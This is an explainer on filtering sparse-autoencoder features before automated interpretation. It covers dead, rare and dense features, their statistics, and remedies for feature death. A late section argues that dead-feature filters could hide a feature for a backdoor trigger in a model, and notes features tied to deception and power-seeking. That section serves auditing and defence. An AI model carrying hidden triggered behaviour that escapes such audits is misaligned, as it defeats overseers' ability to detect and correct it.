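# Filtering learned features before automated interpretation: dead, rare, near-constant and spatially diffuse features

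## What is counted, and where the filter enters an interpretability study

In automated interpretability, a language model writes short descriptions of a neural network's internal parts, and researchers test those descriptions on fresh data. The parts are usually *features*, which are directions in the space of the network's activations (the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output). Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as legal language or a bird's beak. A network can have millions of features, and most studies don't explain them all. Researchers first use simple counts to discard some, such as a feature that never fired, one that fired on three words in ten million, or one that fired nearly everywhere. This step determines which features the results are about, but it often gets only a line or two in an appendix.

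### How an autoencoder produces features

Single neurons tend to fire in several unrelated contexts, so one description rarely fits them. Most researchers therefore take their features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active features at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder and a decoder:

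$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector at one position, which is one token of text (a word or piece of a word) or one patch of an image. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $n$ rows, one per feature. Each row measures how strongly $x$ matches its feature, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The resulting number $z_j$ is the activation value of feature $j$, and the feature is off when $z_j = 0$. The decoder adds the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each weighted by its feature's activation value, to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Column $j$ is the direction of feature $j$. The vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets.

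Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation. The penalty pushes most features to zero at any position. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant, TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values at each position. This fixes the L0, the average number of features active at one position, at $k$.

Many papers call a feature a "latent", and the full set of $n$ features is the dictionary. A dictionary of 16,384 features is ordinary, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4, too many for anyone to read through by hand.

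### One feature, from count to score

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open pipeline for automated interpretation, which is easiest to understand by following a single feature through it.

They began by running 10 million tokens of web text, the probe corpus, through the language model and its SAE in chunks of 256 tokens and recording where each feature fired. For each feature, they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens where it fired and marked the tokens that activated it. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B the marked snippets and the activation values and asked for a concise description. One feature in their illustration fired in phrases like "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". Llama described it, roughly, as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or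 a reversal.

A fluent description can still be wrong, so a language model then has to use the description on snippets that played no part in writing it. The result is the explanation score. Three versions of this test recur in the literature:

- **Detection.** The scorer judges, for each whole snippet, whether the feature fires anywhere in it.
- **Fuzzing.** Some tokens in each snippet carry marks, and the scorer judges whether the marks sit on tokens where the feature really fires.
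- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts an activation value for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true values.

Fuzzing and detection scores can differ for the same explanation. Paulo and colleagues point out that an explanation naming the right token but missing the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

The same procedure works on images with an extra captioning step. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a model caption every patch of an image. They gave the explainer the captions and activation values of five strongly activating images. A simulator then predicted the activation of each patch in five other strongly activating images and five random ones.

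The pre-filter comes in between the recording of activations and the choice of snippets. At that moment the researcher has a table of counts with one row per feature and hasn't yet paid for a single explanation. A pre-filter is a rule that deletes rows from this table. There are four common ones:

- A *dead-feature* filter removes features that did not fire once in a stated amount of data.
- A *rare-feature* filter removes features that fire below a chosen frequency, or on fewer than a chosen number of examples.
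- A *dense-feature* filter removes features that fire on a large share of positions, often more than 10%, with near-constant features as the extreme case.
- A *diffuseness* filter, for image models, removes features whose activation spreads over much of the image instead of concentrating in one region.

Sometimes the filter is part of the evaluation tool. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, computes its interpretability score on a sample of 1,000 non-dead features, with activations from 2 million tokens. Anyone who reports that score has therefore applied a dead-feature filter, even if they don't mention it.

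Removing a feature with a pre-filter is different from giving it a bad grade. In the pipeline of *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), the explainer may return "Uninterpretable" when it finds no consistent pattern in a feature's contexts, and a reader can count that as a failure. A pre-filter removes features before they reach the explainer, so it returns nothing for them.

### Why researchers filter

One reason to filter is cost, though the saving depends on the scoring method. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing explanations costs $200 per million features, or $20 per 100,000. Scoring costs far more. For 100,000 features with 100 snippets each, they estimate $588 for detection with Llama 70B, about $5,500 for detection with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $219,100 for simulation with Claude when the model has to predict one token at a time. A filter that removes three features in ten would save under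 $200 with the cheapest of these methods and about $66,000 with the most expensive. Cost is therefore a weak reason to filter in a study that scores by detection with an open model.

The need for examples is a much stricter constraint. In their comparison experiments, Paulo and colleagues tested each explanation on 100 activating snippets, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, in addition to the 40 used to write it. A feature that fires only 30 times in the whole corpus can't go through that procedure, regardless of budget.

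SAEBench requires less. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe its procedure in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*: each feature gets 12 windows of 21 tokens around its highest activations, 7 more sampled in proportion to activation, and 10 random ones. Fifteen of the activating windows go to the explainer, and the other four join the ten random ones in the test. Even this requirement excludes some features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which follows the SAEBench protocol, discards any feature with no activations left once its top examples are set aside, because none remain for the proportionally sampled windows. The experimenters cached more than 100 candidates per group so that 100 would remain after this filter.

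The share of features removed by requiring a minimum number of activating examples depends on the model. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) required exactly ten and lost 51% of their features on the model Apertus-8B. Their probe corpora were small (10,000 sequences of 32 tokens each), so a larger corpus would presumably have kept some of those features.

All of this assumes an explainer that works from examples, but at least one doesn't. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model an empty image, artificially switch on one feature in its vision encoder, and ask the model what it sees. This step works even if the feature has never fired on any input. Whether a feature has too few examples to be explained therefore depends on the method as well as the feature,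 and having too few doesn't mean the feature has no meaning.

The remaining reason to filter is display, because blank entries are of no use to someone who browses a dictionary or passes its labels to another program. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labels each feature with the five tokens that activate it most. About 1% of the 131,072 features never fired in roughly 83.5 million tokens of mathematics text, and their label would read "no naming data". These blanks do no harm in that study, because the program shows only the ten most active features in a window, which can't include a feature that never fires. A ranking can therefore act as a filter without anyone choosing a threshold.

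### The statistics behind the filters

Take a probe corpus with $N$ positions. Write $z_{ij}$ for the activation of feature $j$ at position $i$, and $\tau$ for the activation cutoff, the value above which the feature counts as active. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Then

$$f_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[z_{ij}>\tau], \qquad \mu_j = \frac{\sum_i z_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[z_{ij}>\tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_{ij}>\tau]}, \qquad M_j = \max_i z_{ij}$$

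are the *firing frequency*, the *mean activation when active* and the *maximum activation*. (The mean has no value for a dead feature, since the denominator is zero.) The fourth statistic is the *number of distinct contexts*, $c_j$: how many separate text windows, documents or images contain at least one firing. It matters because firings bunch together. A feature that fires on 200 tokens in a row in a single document has 200 firings and gives an explainer one example.

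Each of these numbers depends on the feature, the cutoff, the corpus, and the unit the researcher counts.

**The cutoff.** ReLU and TopK produce exact zeros, so $\tau = 0$ is the natural choice, and the $10^{-6}$ in *Beyond a Bag of Features* is effectively zero. The SAEBench recipe, as Wang and colleagues give it, instead sets $\tau$ at 1% of the feature's maximum activation. A higher cutoff lowers $f_j$ and possibly $c_j$, and it raises $\mu_j$ by dropping the weakest firings. Because the maximum can only go up as text is added to the corpus, a cutoff tied to it can make a feature with many faint firings seem rarer as the corpus grows.

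The share of an SAE's features that count as dead or rare depends on the corpus and on how it is split into chunks. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the language model Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that an average of 30% of the features in a layer fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, a frequency of 0.002% or less, and 15% never fired. On a different corpus, closer to the SAE's own training text, those shares fell to 15% and 1%. On the original corpus, lengthening the chunks from 256 to 1,024 tokens alone cut the share that never fired from 15% to 5%.

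A feature's measured frequency also depends on which positions the researcher leaves out. Karvonen and colleagues ignore the special token that opens a text because some SAEs were never trained on it. With one such token in each of their 128-token contexts, a feature that fires only on that token would have a frequency of 1/128, or about 0.8%, if the token were counted. Since they exclude it, the feature's frequency is zero and it is classed as dead.

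**The unit.** For images, Chiaburu and colleagues define the activation of a feature on a whole image as its largest activation on any patch. By that definition one active patch makes the image active, and the two frequencies can be wildly different. Take a 224-by-224-pixel image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes $14 \times 14 = 196$ patches, and a feature that fires on 1% of patches, independently from one patch to the next. The probability that it fires somewhere in an image is

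$$1 - 0.99^{196} \approx 0.86$$

The feature fires on few patches but on nearly every image. A rule that removes every feature firing more than half the time would keep it if the rate is computed over patches and delete it if the rate is computed over images.

Real firings are seldom independent, since a feature for fur will fire on a dozen neighbouring patches of the same dog. Clustering lowers the figure. An exact relation covers every case:

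$$f^{\text{patch}} = f^{\text{image}} \times s$$

where $s$ is the average share of patches on which the feature fires, taken over the images where it fires at all. In the independent case $s$ is about 1.2%, or a little over two patches. If the same feature fired in groups of 14 patches, one group to an image, it would appear in only 14% of images. If it always lit up all 196 at once, it would appear in 1%. A patch frequency of 1% is compatible with any image frequency from 1% to 100%, so a reader who has only one of the two numbers can't work out the other.

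Text has the same problem, with windows in place of images. A feature that fires on 10% of tokens, again independently, fires somewhere in $1 - 0.9^{21} \approx 89\%$ of 21-token windows. For such a feature roughly nine of SAEBench's ten "random" test windows would be active as well, and a judge that answered "active" every time would be right on about 13 windows out of 14. (Clustering softens this too.)

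### The average frequency is fixed in advance

Firing frequencies have one more property that bears on every threshold. Add up the frequencies of all $n$ features, divide by $n$, and swap the order of the two sums:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[z_{ij}>\tau]\Big) = \frac{L_0}{n}$$

The inner sum on the right is the number of features active at position $i$, and its average over positions is the L0. The mean firing frequency therefore equals L0 divided by dictionary size. An SAE with an L0 of 70 and a dictionary of 16,384 features has a mean frequency of 0.43%, regardless of which features it learned.

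This identity follows from arithmetic, so it must hold if both sides use the same cutoff, corpus and unit. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) checks it for a TopK SAE with 32 of 4,096 features active and reports a measured average of 0.0078, which matches 32/4,096. The mean includes dead features, so if 15% of the 16,384 were dead, the rest would average 0.50%. The distribution in the text-to-speech study also has a long tail, as such distributions usually do, so a typical feature can be far from the mean.

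Researchers choose very different values for L0 and dictionary size. The table compares the common 10% threshold for dense features with the mean frequency in seven SAEs.

| SAE | Features | Active per position | Mean firing frequency | 10% threshold ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 32 (Paulo and colleagues) | 131,000 | 51 | 0.04% | about 260 |
| Sparsest setting in Wang and colleagues | 16,384 | 50 | 0.31% | 33 |
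| Text-to-speech SAE | 4,096 | 32 | 0.78% | 13 |
| Matching-pursuit SAE (Chiaburu and colleagues) | 12,288 | 100 | 0.81% | 12 |
| Densest setting in Wang and colleagues | 16,384 | 820 | 5.0% | 2 |
| TopK vision SAE (Chiaburu and colleagues) | 12,288 | about 2,458 | 20% | 0.5 |
| Small, dense TopK SAE (Gao and colleagues) | 2,048 | 512 | 25% | 0.4 |

In the top row, a feature that fires on 10% of tokens is an outlier, about 260 times as active as the average. In the vision SAE with 20% of its features active, the average feature exceeds the 10% threshold. Both vision SAEs come from the same study and have the same number of features, so a single 10% rule would have quite different effects within one paper. Low thresholds have the same problem. In the densest SAE that Wang and colleagues trained, removing features below 0.1% would affect only those at a fiftieth of the mean frequency or less,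 while in the Gemma SAE it would remove even a feature of exactly average frequency.

A claim like "most features are interpretable", or a mean explanation score, is incomplete without a description of the features it covers, because the features that pass the filter (the retained set) may score differently from the ones it removed. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, studies a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. Its main sweep starts from 150 features of one layer, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency, and 141 of them pass a screen for density and sparsity. A percentage of those 141 describes low-to-middling-frequency features from one layer that passed the screen. The sample excluded the rarest fifth of the dictionary and the most active two-fifths.

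## Removing dead features: never active, or not active on this data

Researchers call a feature dead if it never fires on the data they checked, and they check very different amounts. Removing these features looks like the safest of the four filters, because an explainer has no examples to work from, but some of them might fire on other data.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a feature as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens at the end of training. Gao and colleagues adopted the same figure and also use it during training, when a feature stops counting as dead as soon as it fires again. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, studied GraphCast, DeepMind's forecasting model, and counted a feature as dead if it didn't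 fire on 5 million node embeddings. Each node is one of 40,962 points on a mesh around the globe, so 5 million embeddings cover about 122 snapshots of the world's weather. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked for dead features on 256,000 examples during training and 100,000 held-out examples afterwards.

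*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a dead feature more loosely, as one that never activates "or activates extremely rarely". Its example cutoff is a rate below 0.01%, which should be adapted to the case. This definition merges dead features with rare ones. A feature with a rate just under 0.01% fires almost 1,000 times in 10 million tokens, which is plenty for writing and testing an explanation.

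In a very large dictionary, the 0.01% cutoff would remove most features. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained has 33.5 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Firing frequencies add up to this average (the L0), so at most 300/0.0001 = 3 million features can reach 0.01%. At least 30 million features, about 91% of the dictionary, would therefore count as dead, although only 65% were silent over 10 million tokens. The term "dead" is clearer if it is reserved for features that never fire in a stated amount of data.

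### What silence proves

Suppose a feature fires with probability $f$ at each position, independently. The probability that it stays silent at all $N$ positions is $(1-f)^N$. The 95% upper bound on $f$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-f)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

A feature that fires at more than $3/N$ of positions has a probability above 95% of firing at least once in a sample of $N$ positions. A feature that never fires in the sample could still be active at a lower frequency. For example, one that fires once in $N$ positions on average has a 37% chance of not firing in the sample.

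| Data checked | Positions | Highest frequency still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set (Simon and colleagues) | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Probe corpus (van der Ben and colleagues) | 320,000 | 1 in 107,000 |
| Weather window (MacMillan and Ouellette) | 5 million | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Language-model window (Templeton and colleagues) | 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million |

How long the window must be depends on the dictionary. The standard SAE in Simon and colleagues has 64 of 8,192 features active at each position, so a feature of average frequency fires about 780 times in 100,000 positions. They checked that the share of dead features levels off by about 100,000 examples. In Anthropic's largest SAE, the average frequency is below 0.0009%, so a feature of average frequency would have at least a 41% chance of never firing in 100,000 positions.

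The bound is also too optimistic for real data, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. The 320,000 tokens in the table came in 10,000 sequences of 32. If a feature fires in bursts, the number of sequences is the better $N$, and a feature that fired in none of them could still appear in 3 sequences out of 10,000. If it fires on ten tokens whenever it appears, its token frequency could be about 1 in 10,700, ten times the figure in the table. The effective $N$ drops even more for the weather window. If the nodes enter snapshot by snapshot, $N$ is closer to 122 than to 5 million, and a weather pattern could be present in 2.4% of snapshots (about nine days a year) without appearing in the sample.

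Even a tight bound on how often a feature fires applies only to data of the same kind. A feature that never fires in a sample of web text may still fire often on source code. The bound also doesn't explain why the feature didn't fire. Perhaps no realistic input can activate it, perhaps it fired early in training and later died, or perhaps it works but the probe corpus doesn't contain its subject.

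### Why some SAEs are mostly dead

Simon and colleagues wanted to know why the same SAE recipe leaves almost no features dead on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules. They collected activations from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes, and counted dead features before any SAE training on 454 model-layer pairs. They then trained SAEs on one representative layer from each of 14 models, using the same dictionary size, sparsity and range of learning rates. For each model, they kept the run with the lowest reconstruction error.

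After training, the share of dead features ranged from under 5% to over 95%. For every language model in the suite, at least one SAE configuration had no dead features, but for many protein and vision models, most features were dead even in the best configuration. The share also varied between layers of the same model. In the protein model ESM3, it fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

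The layers with many dead features have something in common: a few dimensions of the activation vector take a large, nearly constant value on every input. Suppose one dimension always sits near 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A new feature starts with small random encoder weights. If its weight on that dimension is +0.01, the dimension adds 10 to the feature's *pre-activation* (its value before the ReLU), which swamps everything else, and the feature fires on every input. With a weight of −0.01 the dimension subtracts 10, and the feature never fires. In general, with $\mu$ for the average activation vector and $w_i$ for the encoder weights of feature $i$, the initial pre-activation is

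$$w_i\cdot x = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{varies with the input}}$$

Simon and colleagues measure the balance between the two terms by $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. A feature stays silent if its constant term is more negative than the largest upward swing that $N$ inputs are likely to produce. For random weights and roughly bell-shaped activations, the share of features in this position is

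$$P(\text{always negative}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ is 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. In a TopK SAE a positive pre-activation isn't enough, because the feature also has to rank among the $k$ largest at least once. That raises the bar:

$$P(\text{dead}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

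AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15. With 64 of 8,192 features active, $t_k$ is 2.42, and the formulas predict that 39% of features are negative on every input and 98% are dead in total. The measured share of dead features at the start of training was also about 98%. At a $\gamma$ of 1, almost no features are negative on every input.

Going from 10,000 to 1 million inputs tightens the $3/N$ bound a hundredfold, but at a $\gamma$ of 15 it only lowers the always-negative share from 40% to 38%. If the outliers are the cause, a longer probe corpus won't activate many of the dead features.

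The evidence for the mechanism is good. On synthetic data, deaths rose steadily as the experimenters increased $\gamma$. Across the 454 real pairs, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for features that are always negative and 0.89 for features that lose the TopK competition. The first formula overestimates deaths by 5–15% on some protein-model layers, where extreme inputs are more common than in a normal distribution and occasionally activate a feature that should be dead. In the most convincing test, Simon and colleagues subtracted the mean, and the initial share of dead features dropped from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

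### How far the remedies help

An SAE subtracts a bias from every input, so training can repair the problem by learning $\mu$, but it does so slowly. Features that are positive but outranked revive within about 200,000 steps, as the features ranked above them shrink. A feature that is always negative gets no gradient on its encoder weights, so only a change in the bias can revive it. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias in a synthetic run with $\gamma$ at 20, these features never revived. With a trainable bias and a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of the dictionary was still dead after 2 million steps.

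The best-known remedy is AuxK, the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues. It takes the strongest dead features at each position, typically 512 of them, and trains them to rebuild what the living features got wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2, \qquad e = x-\hat{x}$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the dead features' reconstruction of the error $e$, and $\alpha$ is usually 1/32. The extra loss increases compute by about 10%. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without any remedy. With AuxK, and with each encoder direction initialized parallel to its decoder direction, only 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature SAE were dead.

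AuxK is less effective where outliers are severe. On a middle layer of ESM3, it cut the share of dead features from about 75% to 25%, but in the worst models it couldn't get the share below 75%. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU that AuxK applies before reconstructing the error, which means features that are always negative still get no gradient. AuxK helps by keeping features outside the top k from falling below zero while those in the top k shrink. Ghost gradients, an older method that also sends an artificial training signal to dead features, didn't fix deaths caused by outliers either.

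Starting the bias at the centre of the activations works much better and adds no computation when the SAE runs, but the choice of centre matters. On one layer of the language model ModernBERT-Large, using the ordinary mean raised the initial dead share from 34.5% to 88.3%, because a few tokens with extreme values pulled the mean away from the rest. Using the geometric median, which such tokens hardly move, reduced the share to zero.

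Centring was not enough for the genome model Evo1, where 73% of the dictionary was still dead at the start of training. Only 4 of the model's 4,096 principal directions carry 99% of the variance, and TopK nearly always selects features that align with them. Rescaling all directions to equal variance removed these initial deaths, but it also changes the training objective, since the SAE must then reconstruct low-variance directions as accurately as high-variance ones.

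Outliers don't explain every high dead rate. Templeton and colleagues trained all three of their SAEs on the same layer of the same model, so $\gamma$ was the same, yet about 2% of features were dead in the 1-million-feature SAE, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. Barez and colleagues list other possible causes, including a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training and competition from features that have already captured the common patterns. In one run by Simon and colleagues, a strong penalty killed about 80% of features in an SAE that started with none dead.

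### What a high dead rate implies about missing concepts

A dead share of 65% does not by itself show that an SAE missed most of what the model represents. The three Anthropic SAEs had about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million living features, and the one with the highest dead share also had the most living features available to represent concepts.

The comparison is fairer when the dictionaries are the same size. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one SAE feature could identify with an F1 score above 0.7, which requires both few misses and few false alarms. On ESM3, an ordinary SAE with 8,192 features captured 73 concepts, and a centred one of the same size captured 127. The ordinary SAE therefore missed at least 54 concepts that the centred one captured. A centred SAE with only 2,048 features captured 100.

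The 187 concepts were chosen from a list of 833 because an earlier study had found at least moderately good features for them in a related model, so the count leaves out concepts that SAEs may generally miss. A lower dead share also doesn't guarantee better coverage. Layer normalisation with rescaling, another way of preparing the activations, reduced the dead share on ESM3 to about 20%, but that SAE recovered fewer concepts than the ordinary one.

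A high dead rate is a reason to suspect missing concepts, but examining the dead features won't reveal which ones. Many still have their initial random weights. The missing concepts may share an active feature with something else, or they may be in the reconstruction error, which feature-by-feature explanations don't cover. Deleting dead features loses no explanation that an example-based pipeline could have produced, but it hides how much of the dictionary was unused unless the study reports the number.

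### Telling the three cases apart

The quickest check is to count how often each feature fires on a sample of the SAE's training data. If a feature fires there, it is alive, and the probe corpus did not contain its subject.

If a feature is inactive there too, a researcher can examine its pre-activation, which can be measured even when the activation is zero. TheLORE is to record its largest value over the corpus, its spread and, in a TopK SAE, its gap to the $k$-th largest pre-activation. If a feature never comes within many standard deviations of the cutoff, probably no realistic input will activate it. The number of standard deviations required depends on the layer. In one ESM3 layer, the largest deviation among 100,000 samples was typically 8 standard deviations, against 4.3 for normally distributed data, so a gap of six would be weak evidence that a feature is dead.

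The word "realistic" is needed because, right after initialisation, when the biases are zero, an activation vector equal to the feature's own encoder weights would always activate it, but the model never produces such a vector.

Saved checkpoints can show directly whether a feature died during training. If it fired at an early checkpoint and is silent at the last one on the same data, it died in between. Without checkpoints, the weights may give a clue. A feature that has never fired receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so if its encoder and decoder directions started out parallel, they should still be parallel. If the feature was active for a while, the two directions should have drifted apart. This inference from the training rule fails for SAEs trained with AuxK, which also changes the weights of dead features.

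Adding data on a subject that the corpus lacks can show whether a feature is dead or only inactive on that corpus. This is convenient with weather models, because a physicist knows what data to add. MacMillan and Ouellette found one feature that tracks tropical cyclones and another that follows the extent of Arctic sea ice through the year. In the data for their cyclone test, roughly one node in 10,000 lay inside a cyclone, even though every snapshot contained one. A probe corpus limited to land, or to one season, could leave features like these inactive, and a few well-chosen snapshots would activate them.

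This is harder for language, because nobody knows in advance what an inactive feature represents. One can examine the inputs on which its pre-activation comes closest to the cutoff, or use the steering method of Ferrando and colleagues, which artificially activates the feature and prompts the model to describe what it perceives. Either method can suggest a subject, and running the model on text about that subject then shows whether the feature fires.

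### Features for triggers and unusual behaviour

Dead-feature filters matter most for safety if a model has a behaviour that ordinary text never triggers, such as a hidden response to one particular phrase. There appears to be no documented case of a filter deleting the feature for such a trigger, so this concern remains hypothetical.

Suppose the trigger occurs in one in a million chunks of text. A corpus of 10 million tokens in chunks of 256 has about 39,000 chunks, so the chance that the trigger appears even once is about 4%. If the SAE has a feature for it, that feature will almost certainly look dead, and the filter will remove it before it reaches an explainer.

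An SAE learns features from its own training data. If the trigger was missing from that data as well as from the probe corpus, nothing in training would have led the SAE to learn a feature for it, and keeping the dead features would not help. Filtering them out does harm only when the SAE's training data was broader than the probe corpus, for example when someone trains an SAE on chat logs and measures firing on web text.

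The behaviour might also show up in features that are not silent. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and backdoors in code, and they warn against reading too much into the mere existence of such features. If a hidden behaviour relies on general features like these, a dead-feature filter keeps them, although an explanation based on ordinary text may not mention the trigger. If it relies on a feature specific to the trigger phrase, an auditor has to count firings again on prompts that might set the behaviour off. This means running the model and its SAE over the new prompts with the silent features still in the dictionary, but it doesn't require generating explanations.

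## Removing rare features: too few examples, noise, or specific concepts

A rare-feature filter removes features that fired only a few times on the probe corpus. Some fire rarely because the corpus is small or covers the wrong subjects. Others are by-products of training with no apparent meaning, and still others represent something rare, such as one type of heart catheter. All three kinds have low firing counts, so the filter removes features for specific concepts along with noise.

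### Two rules and their settings

A *frequency floor* keeps a feature if its firing frequency reaches a chosen value, such as Barez and colleagues' example of 0.01%. A *minimum count* keeps a feature if it has at least $m$ examples in the corpus. This is roughly equivalent to a frequency floor of $m/N$, where $N$ is the number of positions in the corpus, so the equivalent floor falls as the corpus grows.

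Delphi, the open-source library that Paulo and colleagues released with their pipeline, has a setting for the minimum number of examples per feature. A sample configuration for an earlier version sets it to 200, which is one example per 50,000 tokens on their corpus of 10 million tokens.

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, compared several SAE designs on the language model Llama-3.2-1B with a much lower minimum. They kept features with activation values above 15 and at least four active contexts in 10 million tokens. They call the features that pass "interpretable", and count 5,319 out of 16,384 for their own design and 2,916 for a TopK SAE. This number comes from the filter alone, with no explanation or score behind it. (In a separate test, GPT-4o rated 100 features per method for coherence.)

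In the TopK SAE, 97% of features fired at least once, so about 79% of the dictionary fired and still failed the filter. The four-context minimum probably caused few of these failures, because with 48 to 72 features active per token, the average feature fires roughly 30,000 to 44,000 times in 10 million tokens. The activation threshold is a more likely cause, and a threshold of 15 is stricter in SAEs whose activations are smaller.

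### How corpus size decides which features pass

Suppose a feature fires with frequency $f$, independently at each position. In $N$ positions, it fires $\lambda = fN$ times on average, and the actual number of firings $X$ approximately follows a Poisson distribution. The probability that the feature passes a minimum of $m$ is

$$P(X \ge m) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

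Take 320,000 tokens and a minimum of ten, the settings with which van der Ben and colleagues lost about half of one model's features:

- A feature that fires once per 100,000 tokens has 3.2 expected firings and passes about 0.2% of the time.
- A feature that fires three times per 100,000 tokens has 9.6 expected firings and passes about half the time.
- A feature that fires ten times per 100,000 tokens has 32 expected firings and fails only about twice in a million samples.

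With 3.2 million tokens, the rarest of these would also have 32 expected firings and would pass almost every time. Whether a feature passes therefore depends on the size of the corpus as much as on how often the feature fires. To pass a minimum of ten with 95% probability, a feature needs 15.7 expected firings, about five times as many as it needs to fire at least once with the same probability (the $3/N$ bound for dead features).

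The table applies the same calculation to four rules, assuming that each firing yields a separate example.

| Rule | Positions checked | Approximate floor | Frequency that passes 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 contexts (Zeng and colleagues) | 10 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 200 examples (Delphi configuration) | 10 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 10 examples (van der Ben and colleagues) | 320,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
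| 10 proteins (Boltz-1 SAE) | 196,175 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 12,500 |

The rule in the last row comes from *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, where a position is one residue (one amino acid in a protein chain). The rule is stricter than it looks in the table, because a feature counts as firing only when it reaches 60% of its maximum activation.

Because firings come in bursts, a rule that requires ten firings can keep many more rare features than one that requires ten contexts. If a feature fires in bursts of ten consecutive tokens, with one burst per 100,000 tokens on average, it will have an average of 3.2 bursts in 320,000 tokens. It passes the firing rule 96% of the time, since one burst is enough, but passes the context rule only 0.2% of the time, since it needs ten bursts. Counting contexts is better, but it takes a larger corpus to keep the same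 features.

### The ultra-low-frequency cluster of 2023

Researchers have suspected that rare features are noise since early work on SAEs. In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and found a cluster of features that fired far less often than the rest. In one of their SAEs, 7% of the features were in this *ultra-low-frequency* cluster, and another 4% were dead.

In an independent replication soon afterwards, the cluster was much larger. About 60% of the features fired on fewer than 1 token in 10,000, and a clear gap separated them from the others. They didn't seem interpretable, and removing them lowered the SAE's reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

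Strangely, nearly all of these features had almost the same encoder direction. In the cluster, 97.5% of features had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average direction (1 would mean an identical direction), and 95% fired together on one input. Features that all detect the same thing can't each stand for a different rare concept. Their decoder directions differed, though, and nobody worked out what the shared encoder direction meant. A second SAE, trained from a different random seed, had a cluster with almost the same direction, so the shared direction was not an accident of one training run.

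One proposed explanation is the sparsity penalty. If a feature doesn't help with reconstruction, the penalty lowers its activation whenever it fires, so it fires less and less. Features under the same pressure might end up with similar encoder weights. If this explanation is right, these features should become steadily rarer until they are dead. In the replication, however, they began to fire more often late in training, after about 1.6 billion tokens, and by 2 billion most fired between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 10,000 times. The penalty may still have created the cluster, but it doesn't explain this increase.

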